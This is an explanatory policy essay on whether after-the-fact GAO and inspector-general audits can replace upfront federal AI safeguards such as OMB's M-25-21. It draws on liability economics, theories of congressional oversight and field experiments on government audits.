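# Can after-the-fact government audits replace upfront AI safety requirements?

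## What do federal auditors do, and what rules already apply to government AI?

US federal agencies report more than 3,600 uses of artificial intelligence (AI). To guard against failures in these systems, the government can set upfront requirements, such as tests or risk assessments, that an agency must meet before it uses a system. It can also rely on after-the-fact audits, in which independent auditors examine a system already in use, report what they find and recommend changes.

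Audits of federal agencies come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and from inspectors general (IGs), who work inside the agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues most of the upfront AI requirements. Agencies are currently subject to both the audits and the requirements.

### GAO and the inspectors general

Congress created GAO in 1921. Its head, the Comptroller General, may investigate anything connected with the receipt, spending and use of public money, and may evaluate the results of any program the government runs under existing law. GAO also has a right to agency records and can go to court to enforce it. GAO's protocols for dealing with agencies (GAO 2019) list these powers and the three ways its work begins: a mandate from Congress, a request from Congress, or the Comptroller General's own decision.

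In practice, Congress sets nearly all of GAO's agenda. According to GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, work that Congress requested or mandated took 96 percent of the office's engagement resources in fiscal year 2025, and work initiated by the Comptroller General took the rest. Under protocols issued in 2004, GAO gives priority to mandates, then to requests from congressional leaders and senior committee members, and then to requests from individual members. An AI system that no committee is worried about is therefore a low priority for GAO, even if it has serious faults.

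An inspector general heads an independent audit and investigation office inside a federal agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 statutory inspectors general, 63 of them under the Inspector General Act of 1978. The president appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, and the rest are appointed by the heads of the agencies or other bodies they oversee. Some reviews are required by statute or requested by Congress or the president, but inspectors general can also open reviews themselves in response to a complaint or concern.

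Inspectors general have direct access to their agency's records, and they can subpoena documents and take testimony under oath. An agency head cannot forbid an audit, except in some cases on national security grounds. These legal powers are broad, but recent staff cuts affect how far auditors can use them. An inspector general's jurisdiction generally covers a single agency and its contractors and grantees, while GAO can compare how two dozen departments handle the same AI rule.

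Inspectors general carry out several kinds of review. A performance audit typically covers a whole program. An inspection or evaluation is usually narrower, and its standards for evidence and documentation are less demanding. An investigation examines the conduct of a particular employee, contractor or grantee, and can lead to prosecution or dismissal.

### How an audit proceeds

GAO and the inspectors general both conduct performance audits under GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which auditors call the Yellow Book. A GAO audit opens with a letter that tells the agency the subject, the source of the request and the main questions. The agency is expected to hold a first meeting, the entrance conference, within 14 days of GAO's request. The auditors then collect records, interview officials and assemble their findings, each of which has four elements:

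- **Criteria:** the law, rule or accepted practice against which the auditors compare what the agency does.
- **Condition:** what the agency is actually doing.
- **Cause:** the reason the condition departs from the criteria.
- **Effect:** the harm, or the risk of harm, that results.

A recommendation usually addresses the cause. A recent inspection at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) was not strictly an audit, but it followed the same reasoning and has all of these parts. In May 2026 the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* measured the department against criteria including its own regulation that every IT system needs an authorization to operate (ATO) before it goes into service. Of the department's 82 operational AI uses, 73 had started without one. The inspectors traced this to an implementation process that prioritized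 AI adoption over cybersecurity and governance. The effect they described was a risk that the systems could lack critical security controls and expose data, not a recorded breach. They recommended a process to ensure that the department completes a risk assessment, an ATO decision and an impact analysis before any AI technology enters its network.

Before publishing a report, GAO generally gives the agency 7 to 30 days to comment on a draft. It asks the agency to state a single position on the findings and explain any disagreement. After GAO issues a recommendation, the agency's head must by law send Congress a written statement of what the agency has done or plans to do. GAO lists the recommendation as open in a public database until GAO either accepts that the agency has implemented it or closes it for another reason.

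USDA's office of the chief information officer agreed with all four of the inspectors' recommendations and estimated that it would complete the new pre-launch process by December 31, 2026. That is about 17 months after fieldwork began in July 2025. The inspectors did not recommend that the department switch off the 73 uses in the meantime.

### What auditors cannot do

Neither GAO nor an inspector general can halt an AI system, fine an agency or compel it to fix anything. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO and Inspector General Recommendations to Agencies* (2026) describes a recommendation as "a formal suggestion" and notes that neither kind of auditor can force an agency to act. GAO writes in *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up* that Congress and agency managers can choose whether to implement its recommendations. GAO can sue to obtain records, but it can't sue to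 make an agency correct the problems those records reveal. An official may lose their job after an inspector general's investigation while the AI system stays in use.

Agencies have some duties after an audit ends. A 1982 OMB circular, cited in GAO's *Audit Recommendations*, directs them to ensure that audit recommendations are implemented promptly. The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act of 2019 also requires them to report publicly on recommendations that stay open for more than a year, with a timeline for those they are adopting and a detailed justification for those they have rejected. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, points out in *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations* that the act does not require agencies to carry out the recommendations.

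The pressure to comply has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from Congress, which can hold hearings, attach conditions to funding or change the law. Inspectors general have a faster way to alert Congress when they find a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem. They must report it immediately to the agency's head, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven days. This "seven-day letter" speeds up the warning, but the agency or those with authority over it still decide whether to stop the system.

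### The upfront rules, 2020 to 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on trustworthy AI in the federal government, in December 2020. It required agencies to compile AI use case inventories, which list the ways they use AI. Section 5 also called for a plan to bring each existing application into line with the order or retire it. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), GAO checked 23 civilian agencies against the order and other federal AI rules. It recommended that several of them, including the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and the Interior, produce the plans that section 5 required.

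Congress passed the AI in Government Act of 2020 in the same month that the president acted. It requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI, including best practices against discriminatory effects. Two years later, the Advancing American AI Act, part of the annual defense authorization law, made the inventory a legal requirement. In December 2023, GAO reported that OMB still had not issued the guidance on acquisition and use.

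In March 2024, five months after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, OMB issued a memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known by its number, M-24-10. The memorandum drew its authority from that order and the two acts of Congress. It set minimum risk management practices for AI that affects the public's rights or safety, and treated "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" systems as separate categories.

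President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The revocation did not itself withdraw M-24-10, which remained in place until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The new memorandum urges agencies to adopt AI faster and remove bureaucratic obstacles, but it keeps a set of mandatory safeguards, now for a single category of "high-impact" AI.

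### What M-25-21 requires

AI is high-impact when an agency uses its output as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect certain interests, or that affect them in a legal, material or binding way. These are civil rights, civil liberties and privacy; access to housing, credit, employment and other programs; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure; and strategic assets. A system that meets this definition is high-impact even if a human makes the decision. OMB also presumes 15 kinds of use to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, conducting risk assessments of people seeking asylum and deciding eligibility for benefits. An agency official can rebut the presumption in writing, for instance by showing that the output is only a minor input to the decision. Much therefore depends on how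 an agency interprets "principal basis".

For each high-impact use, the agency must follow seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects the outcomes expected in real use. An agency without access to a vendor's code or model must find another method, such as querying the service and examining its answers.
2. Complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and a schedule for reassessment. A reviewer from the agency who took no part in development must examine it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.
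3. Monitor performance and adverse effects once the system is running, including effects that come from changes in the system or in its surroundings.
4. Train and assess the people who operate it.
5. Provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. Give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.
7. Offer end users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate, and use what they say.

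Only the first two are inherently finished before launch. The rest take effect mostly or entirely while the system is in use, so the upfront rules already include some after-the-fact checking by the agency itself.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put these practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". No auditor has a comparable power. But the agency responsible for stopping the use is the same one that built or bought the system, and OMB does not require an outside body to approve a system before launch. OMB can ask for the documentation afterwards, through the annual inventory, periodic reviews or a direct request.

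Agencies can be exempted from the minimum practices in several ways. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more practices for a particular system after finding, in a written risk assessment, that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and, where the law allows, publish a summary with the justification. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency, which makes the waiver decision less independent. Pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. Elements of the intelligence community do not have to follow the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a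 national security system.

### The authorization to operate

The authorization to operate is an older control that applies to information systems whether or not they contain AI. A senior official reviews the evidence on a system's security, specifies any changes, and then decides whether it may run, accepting the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to assess security risk, and OMB Circular A-130 sets the authorization requirements.

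OMB keeps this process separate from the AI risk review, and neither substitutes for the other. An ATO depends on whether a system protects its information from intrusion, loss and misuse. It does not establish that a model's predictions are accurate or fair. A benefits tool could pass its security review and still reject eligible applicants. Their scope also differs, since M-25-21 applies to the AI function and not to the whole system around it. An agency that adds an AI feature to software with an existing ATO may need to revisit both reviews.

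### How binding the rules are

These rules differ in how firmly they bind an agency and in who can take them away.

| Instrument | Example | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Advancing American AI Act: agencies must keep an inventory | Congress, by passing another law |
| Executive order | Executive Order 13960: bring AI into line with the order or retire it | The president |
| OMB memorandum | M-25-21: minimum practices for high-impact AI | OMB, or the president by instructing it |
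| Departmental regulation | USDA's rule that every IT system needs an ATO | The department, within the limits of federal law and OMB policy |
| Voluntary framework | AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | NIST can withdraw it, and an agency under no other obligation can simply not use it |

The OMB memorandum sets the safeguards that matter most here, which are testing and an impact assessment before launch. Congress required OMB to issue guidance but let it choose the safeguards. A future OMB director could drop the testing requirement without a vote in Congress, as long as some guidance remained to satisfy the statute. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so people harmed when an agency violates it cannot rely on the memorandum itself.

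Withdrawals of this kind can also undo an auditor's work. In 2023 GAO recommended that OMB publish a roadmap for its AI policy guidance. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented in July 2024, reasoning that Executive Order 14110 contained what was needed, but the order was withdrawn six months later.

For audits to replace OMB's minimum practices, auditors would have to find a failing system before it did serious harm, and the agency, which they cannot compel to act, would have to repair it or shut it down. One can test the first condition by comparing when auditors reported a problem with when the system went into use and when the damage began. One can test the second by measuring what share of recommendations agencies carry out and how long they take. The upfront rules need the same scrutiny, since agencies do not always comply with those either.

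## Under what conditions can checks afterwards replace rules set in advance?

Economists have studied a similar choice for accidents caused by private companies. A government can require a company to take precautions in advance, or it can make the company pay for any harm afterwards, expecting that threat to make it careful. The economists' conclusions only partly apply to federal agencies, because auditors can only recommend changes, whereas courts can order damages. Field experiments on audits of local officials and polluting factories give some idea of how much that difference matters.

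### Four factors from the economics of accidents

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared safety regulation with liability in tort, which allows an injured person to sue for damages. Four factors determine which works better:

- whether the company or the regulator knows more about the risk;
- whether the company could pay in full for the harm it does;
- whether anyone would sue it;
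- how much each system costs to run.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts most of this into mathematics. Each party chooses how much to spend on care, x. More care lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do harm h. The best choice for society minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A party that faces only the threat of a lawsuit minimizes something else:

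x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that a victim sues after harm occurs, and y is the party's assets, which limit what it can pay. Suppose a company could do $1 million of harm, owns $400,000 and has a 50 percent chance of being sued. It will take only as much care as it would if the possible harm were $200,000.

In the model, the regulator cannot observe the risk each party creates, so it sets one standard for everyone, at the level that suits the average risk. As a result, low-risk parties spend too much on care and high-risk parties spend too little. Liability does better than regulation unless q or y is low enough, or the parties' risks are similar enough for one standard to suit them all.

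An audit differs most from a lawsuit in the ability to pay. An agency has plenty of money, but auditors cannot make it pay for harm, so in the model's terms y is zero unless a bad audit hurts the agency in some other way. Officials may take care out of professional pride or fear of embarrassment, and Congress can add pressure. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on what agencies do, although he considers Congress poorly designed for the task. An audit leads to such pressure only if a committee takes up the auditors' findings.

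Shavell observes that injurers often escape suit when the harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source. For an agency, the equivalent of escaping suit is that no auditor examines a faulty system while it is doing harm. The harm from faulty government software can be both dispersed and hard to trace. A person who loses a benefit may never learn that a model contributed to the decision, and a committee that receives no complaints has little reason to request an audit.

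The case for checks afterwards is stronger when it comes to knowledge of the risk, because an agency that uses an AI model to flag suspicious claims should understand its own data and caseworkers better than OMB's staff do. But OMB's rule, M-25-21, is more flexible than the uniform standard in Shavell's model, since it requires a test before launch and lets the agency design it. The agency may also know very little about a system it has bought, particularly if the vendor keeps the system's workings secret. A testing requirement then makes the agency learn what Shavell's basic model assumes it already knows. Shavell also considers cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties do not, and finds that regulation can then correct for parties that underestimate the danger.

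Administrative cost can favor either approach. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) also compares liability, which applies after the fact ("ex post"), with regulation, which applies before it ("ex ante"). The 1987 working paper that preceded it contrasts cutting down a tree in one's yard with air pollution. Threatening lawsuits is a cheaper way to make people careful with trees than requiring permits, while well-designed rules on air pollution cost less than letting every victim go to court. Audits have the same cost advantage as the threat of lawsuits in the tree example, because auditors can concentrate on the systems that seem most troubling. A testing requirement costs money for every system it covers, including those that would have worked well anyway. OMB reduces that cost by limiting its requirement to high-impact uses.

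Liability may be enough for a company with substantial assets and alert customers. An audited agency is more like a company that will probably not be sued and could not pay damages if it were. In Shavell's model, regulation works better than liability for such a company.

### Why governments often use both

Drug manufacturers in the United States must test a medicine before they sell it, and patients it harms can still sue. Shavell explains why such combinations are common with a model in which the threat of a lawsuit pushes the riskiest parties to take more care than the rule requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would if nobody could sue, which spares low-risk parties some expense. If the threat is too weak to make any party do more than the rule requires, combining the two has no benefit, and the best standard is as strict as it would be without lawsuits.

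Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar result from a different starting point. Under a negligence rule, an injurer pays only if a court decides that it took less care than the law demands. The injurer cannot be sure in advance how much care the court will require. If this uncertainty is small, a little extra care greatly reduces the chance of being held liable, so injurers tend to take too much. If it is large, extra care reduces that chance only slightly, and injurers tend to take too little. An upfront minimum raises care in both situations, which helps only when injurers would otherwise take too little. In a comment on the article, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) describe the original claim as a conjecture and complete the argument by adding one mild premise.

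In this analysis, the efficient upfront minimum is lower than the ideal level of care because liability makes up the difference. Kolstad and colleagues suggest using regulation alone where a lawsuit has no chance of success. That might be the case when a harm is so new that nobody understands its consequences, or when many victims each lose so little that they may not notice. Errors in a large automated benefits program could fit the second description.

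The economic theory supports relaxing AI testing requirements in favor of later audits only if the prospect of an audit makes agencies more careful. It is not enough for auditors to catch problems that testing misses. If audits have little consequence for an agency, the requirements should stay as strict as they would be without any audits.

Some harms also continue after the agency has corrected the fault. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but it can't fully compensate a patient for a missed diagnosis. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* models injuries for which money is only partial compensation, such as death or serious bodily harm, when victims can affect their own exposure to risk. In this model, liability for negligence is inefficient on its own, and the best policy may combine it with a safety standard.

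### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have studied this problem in Congress, which has to supervise hundreds of programs with limited time. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two kinds of oversight, which Magazinnik summarizes in the MIT course *Introduction to the American Political Process*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor agencies and report problems. For example, it might give them access to information or the right to challenge a decision in court.

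McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress prefer "fire alarm" oversight, which responds to complaints, to "police patrol" oversight, which relies on routine inspections. Patrols take up time on programs that no voter is complaining about, while responding to alarms lets members solve problems their constituents care about and take credit for it. Interest groups also do most of the monitoring for them. On this view, Congress can keep agencies under control with few routine inspections.

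A GAO audit resembles a patrol in its methods, since the auditors read records and visit offices. But Congress sets nearly all of GAO's agenda, so someone often has to raise an alarm before an audit begins. This is a sensible use of a small staff if the people a system harms can recognize and report the harm, but it works badly if they can't. For example, thousands of applicants who are rejected without explanation may all blame the program's rules instead of the system.

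Fire alarms also depend on rules set in advance. The public AI inventory and M-25-21's provisions for appeals and feedback are examples, and all of them come from rules that OMB or Congress set. A government that abolished every upfront requirement would lose some of the signals it needs to correct problems later. The current alarms are also incomplete, because M-25-21 itself gives the public no rights to enforce in court.

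Magazinnik cites an objection from the political scientist Rachel Potter, who argues that the relationship between Congress and the agencies is less hierarchical than McCubbins and Schwartz assumed, because agencies respond strategically to Congress's procedures and have the advantage of moving first. With AI, an agency decides how to describe a system in its inventory and whether to classify it as high-impact. It makes these decisions before any outsider thinks of complaining, and they affect what outsiders can see.

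### The case for correcting problems afterwards

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer is a prominent advocate of what he calls "permissionless innovation", the view that people should by default be free to try new technologies and that governments should deal with problems if they appear. The main arguments for this approach are that rules become outdated quickly, delay useful tools, and require regulators to guess at risks that nobody has yet observed. Advocates usually have private companies in mind, but these arguments apply to agencies too.

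The first argument is serious because AI changes fast. A rule that requires a particular technical test may make little sense once agencies adopt a different kind of model, whereas an auditor can examine the system in use. OMB's 2024 memorandum was replaced after about a year because the administration changed, not because it was out of date, and its successor kept the testing requirement. A rule that requires testing under realistic conditions, without specifying the technology, should stay useful longer than one that sets a numerical threshold for a certain type of software.

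A fair comparison of upfront rules and later checks has to count the harm caused by delay, which is easy to overlook. If a good system would shorten the wait for disability payments, every month of review keeps applicants waiting longer, and few if any are likely to know that a better system was available. An agency that is publicly criticized for harmful launches but not for slow ones will tend to review too much.

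Upfront standards can also encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out that courts make errors, so companies cannot predict when they will lose a lawsuit, and this risk discourages some from entering a market or trying something new. A safety standard removes some of that risk if companies that meet it face smaller penalties or none. The argument is weaker for agencies, which face audits more often than damages. Still, an official who has met a clear standard might launch a system more readily than one who must guess what an auditor will object to in three years.

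The argument about guesswork has the most support in economic theory, since Shavell's uniform standard fits so many parties badly because the regulator lacks information. Experience with real users also reveals faults that no test would have found. But one purpose of requiring tests is to replace guesses with evidence. Without that requirement, the agency gathers its evidence from the people the system harms. In a private market, a company that loses dissatisfied customers has a reason to fix its product even if no regulator intervenes. A government agency doesn't face that pressure when it handles benefit applications, because applicants cannot go elsewhere.

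Correcting problems afterwards makes most sense for systems whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to see and reverse. If an internal tool that summarizes meeting notes performs badly, for example, its users will notice within days and stop relying on it. The case for relying on later correction is much weaker when a system makes decisions about people who cannot see how it works.

### A worked example

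In a hypothetical benefits system, a fault produces 400 wrongful decisions a month, each affecting a different person. Auditors report the fault 20 months after launch, and the agency takes another 24 months to fix it. Over those 44 months, the fault affects 400 × 44 = 17,600 people.

If a quick warning leads to a fix by month 18, the total falls to 400 × 18 = 7,200. Suppose instead that the agency tests the system before launch, with a 70 percent chance of catching the fault. A missed fault lasts the full 44 months and affects 17,600 people, so the expected number of people affected is 0.3 × 17,600 = 5,280.

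| Policy | Fix at month 44 | Fix at month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 17,600 | 7,200 |
| Test before launch, then audit | 5,280 | 2,160 |

With these numbers, a test backed by slow audits protects more people than a quick warning without a test. If the test had less than about a 59 percent chance of catching the fault, though, the quick warning alone would protect more people. Faster auditing would have a limited effect because the repair takes up most of the time. If the auditors reported at month 10 and the agency still took 24 months to make the repair, 13,600 people would be affected.

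The comparison so far favors testing unfairly, because it assumes that the system has a fault and that testing causes no delay. A fuller version needs six quantities:

- f, the probability that the system has a serious fault at launch;
- c, the chance that the test catches the fault;
- n, the number of wrongful decisions it causes each month, beyond those that the old process would have made;
- T, the number of months from launch to repair;
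- d, the number of months by which testing delays the launch;
- b, the benefit lost in each month of delay, expressed as the number of wrongful decisions that would be equally bad.

The expected cost of relying on audits alone is:

f × n × T

The expected cost of testing first is:

f × (1 − c) × n × T + d × b

Testing is the better policy when the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay:

f × c × n × T > d × b

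Suppose that testing takes three months and each month of delay does as much harm as 300 wrongful decisions, for a total of 900. If a repair would come at month 44, testing is worthwhile when the system has more than about a 7 percent chance of containing the fault. If a repair would come at month 18, the chance must exceed about 18 percent. For a system with a 10 percent chance, the right policy therefore depends on how fast the agency responds to a warning. Below about 7 percent, relying on later correction is better in either case.

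The formula treats all wrongful decisions as equally serious, although losing a home is much worse than receiving a payment late. It leaves out the money spent on testing and assumes that the agency can repair any fault found in testing within the three-month delay. It also assumes that auditors find the faults a test missed as quickly as they find others. But a fault that escapes a good test may be subtle enough to take auditors longer to find, which would make testing somewhat less valuable than the table suggests.

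### What happened when governments audited more

The formula treats the agency's behavior as fixed, but officials who expect an audit may take more care from the start, which would prevent harm before the audit takes place. Researchers have measured this effect in several countries, mainly by studying corruption.

In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government grants. A village normally had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. After the grants were awarded but before construction began, Olken arranged for officials in 283 randomly chosen villages to learn that auditors would certainly examine their project. Engineers later dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. The research team used these estimates, along with local prices and wages, to estimate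 what each road had cost, then compared that figure with what the village said it had spent.

On average, about 24 percent of the reported spending was missing. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, when auditors had not yet visited most of the villages in the audit group. The improvement therefore came largely from officials stealing less because they expected an audit. The experiment provides little evidence on whether officials correct a problem once auditors have reported it.

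Olken also tried something close to a fire alarm. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money, and in others it also handed out anonymous comment forms. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but neither measure reduced total missing spending by a statistically significant amount. The invitations did reduce theft from the wage budget, apparently because workers had a personal interest in their own pay, but they had no effect on theft of materials, where the loss fell on everyone. The comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, which prevented village leaders from directing the forms to their supporters. Such alarms seem to work when the people who can raise them have lost something themselves and can bypass the officials responsible.

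Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, studied a much larger program. Brazil's federal comptroller has chosen municipalities for audit by public lottery since 2003, and by February 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them, some more than once. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two in each municipality, checking accounts and inspecting public works. Because the choice was random, the researchers could compare municipalities undergoing their first audit with others that had been audited before. An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made subsequent legal action 20 percent more likely.

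An audit also reduced corruption by 7.5 percent in neighboring municipalities with local media, where mayors were likely to hear about the results. Avis and colleagues used a model of mayors' and voters' behavior to separate the possible causes, and estimated that fear of legal consequences accounted for 72 percent of the reduction. They found no evidence that audits reduced mismanagement, such as incomplete paperwork or poor storage of food or medical equipment.

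Other research that Avis and colleagues review also suggests that audits can reduce corruption. In one Brazilian experiment, the comptroller warned 120 municipalities in May 2009 that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Zamboni and Litschig found that this temporary increase in audit risk reduced the share of local procurement processes involving waste or corruption by about 20 percent. In Puerto Rico, Bobonis and co-authors found that audit reports released just before an election reduced corruption in the short term, but the improvement later faded.

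In the more recent *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied Brazil's career officials rather than its mayors. They report that the only short-run improvement after an audit was in managerial practices. The improvement lasted four years and appeared only in highly corrupt municipalities. This qualifies the finding on mismanagement, since it suggests that audits can improve administration where it is very bad. But it is discouraging that the audits changed little else, even though Brazilian law threatens corrupt officials with severe penalties.

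In the Indian state of Gujarat, the problem was the auditors themselves. Highly polluting factories had to submit an annual environmental audit, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Half of them kept the existing system. For the other half, the researchers and the state regulator made four changes:

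1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent independent technicians to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they linked the auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29 percent of audits. The reforms made a false report about 80 percent less likely, and pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants reduced pollution the most, which fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The researchers introduced the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

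GAO does not depend on the agencies it audits for its income, so it avoids the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's system. OMB's upfront rule is more vulnerable to such a conflict, because even the independent reviewer of an impact assessment comes from the agency that wants to use the system. The Gujarat results suggest that an upfront requirement can produce a lot of false assurance if nobody independent checks the tests.

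### Why these results may not apply to AI audits

The experiments show that audits can change behavior, but the officials and companies in them risked penalties, not just a recommendation. Brazil's comptroller sends its reports to prosecutors and the federal police. The number of mayors convicted of misconduct rose from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009, partly because of the audits. A convicted mayor cannot run for office for at least five years. Gujarat's regulator can fine a plant or close it. If the threat of legal action explains most of the effect in Brazil, an audit without that threat should achieve considerably less.

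The Indonesian experiment is the best evidence against that conclusion. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and most of the auditors' findings concerned procedure and would not have proved a crime. The main penalty was social, since auditors read their results aloud at a public village meeting, though villages could also lose future grants. Publicity can therefore deter some misconduct even when prosecution is unlikely. GAO publishes its findings too, but a federal manager who approved a faulty model may have changed jobs by then and will probably never meet the people it affected, while a village official has to face the neighbors whose road was built too thin. In the Indonesian villages that knew an audit was coming, almost 20 percent of spending was still missing.

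Whether audits can replace rules also depends on the kind of failure. A mayor who diverts money can decide to stop when the risk of exposure rises, but an official whose model rejects eligible applicants may not know it is doing so. The threat of an audit can persuade that official to test the system more carefully, but it can't deter an error that nobody has noticed. Most AI failures probably resemble Brazil's mismanagement cases more than its corruption cases, and Avis and colleagues found no fall in mismanagement.

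None of the experiments tested audits as a replacement for upfront requirements. Brazilian mayors were already subject to laws on public money, and Gujarat's factories already had to meet pollution limits. The researchers measured how much better people obeyed existing rules when someone checked. The results are therefore good evidence for adding audits to M-25-21. The memorandum's order to stop using noncompliant high-impact AI gives an auditor's finding some of the force it would otherwise lack. The results are much weaker evidence for replacing the memorandum with audits.

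## What can auditors measure AI against when no rule binds the agency?

Auditors of high-impact AI can compare an agency's conduct with the minimum practices in M-25-21. Much of the government's AI falls outside those practices because it is either not high-impact or part of a national security system. Auditors can examine that AI too, but they need another criterion, because a finding is a claim that an agency fell short of one.

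Suppose auditors find that an agency's model flags 8 percent of honest claims as suspicious. If the agency has set a limit of 5 percent, the auditors can report that the model exceeds it. If the agency has set no limit but a recognized standard calls for one, they can report that the limit is missing. If neither exists, they can report the error rate but have no benchmark to judge it against, and the agency can reply that 8 percent is good enough.

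In July 2025 GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effect in laws, executive orders and OMB guidance. But the duties it summarizes for agencies in general are mostly administrative, such as keeping an inventory, having a chief AI officer and publishing an AI strategy. They are little help to an auditor who wants to know whether a particular model works well enough, so the auditor has to look for an accepted practice to measure it against.

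### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

GAO published its own set of practices, the AI Accountability Framework, in June 2021. It drew on a two-day forum with experts from government, industry and nonprofits, as well as interviews and a review of the literature. The framework contains 31 "key practices" under four principles:

- Governance: set clear goals, assign responsibilities, hire people with the right skills and plan for the risks specific to AI.
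- Data: document where the data came from, and assess its reliability, security and possible biases.
- Performance: define metrics, test the system against them, look for bias and arrange human supervision.
- Monitoring: watch for "drift", in which the data or the model changes over time, record any corrections and reassess whether the system is still useful.

For each practice, GAO lists questions for auditors to ask and evidence to collect. To assess whether goals are clear, for example, auditors ask what the agency expects the system to achieve, whether the agency has the money, staff and time it needs, and how consistently it measures progress. They then collect the agency's plans and check whether the goals are specific and measurable.

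The practices in GAO's framework cover how an agency manages a system, but the agency decides how well the system must perform. An agency should define precise metrics and decide how much drift is acceptable, but GAO does not set a minimum score or a range for drift. An auditor could use the framework to criticize an agency for having no limit on false alarms, but would struggle to use it to criticize one that had chosen a limit of 10 percent.

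Auditors can still find serious faults by asking about process. GAO describes a health care model that scored patients to identify those who might benefit from extra help. Its developers used past health care spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients tend to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model scored them too low. GAO's data practices include assessing the variables in a model, and an auditor who asked why the developers had chosen spending might have found the problem.

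GAO called a practice "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important. Officials from three federal agencies and two inspector general offices reviewed the draft. These steps give auditors a reasonable basis for calling the practices accepted, but they are not evidence that agencies that follow the practices have fewer failures.

### Other standards

Auditors can also use GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, known as the Green Book. The Federal Managers' Financial Integrity Act of 1982 makes these standards binding on executive agencies. Managers must design and document controls that give reasonable assurance that the agency will achieve its objectives. The standards are very general because they apply to a payroll office as much as to an AI model. An auditor could use them to object that nobody is responsible for checking a model's output,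 but they do not specify how to test a model for bias or drift.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework deals specifically with AI. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, calls it "a voluntary process" in its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), so the framework binds an agency only if a law, an order or the agency's own policy requires it.

An agency will find its own policy the hardest criterion to dispute, because its leaders wrote it. But an agency can protect itself from criticism by writing a policy that requires little. In April 2026 GAO reported that four agencies, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI. Officials said their policies did not require them to collect any. GAO could say the agencies were missing a chance to learn which contract terms work, such as those on testing or data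 rights, but it could not say they had broken their own rules.

### How the criterion changes a finding

Inspectors who reviewed the Department of Agriculture in 2026 found that 73 of its AI uses had started without the authorization that the department's own regulation required. They could cite this violation without having to persuade anyone that authorization was a good idea.

GAO had no comparable rule on AI governance to cite when it reviewed the Defense Department's AI strategies in 2022. It recommended that the department issue guidance telling its organizations to "consider" the governance practices in GAO's framework. An official could comply with that guidance by considering the practices and rejecting them all.

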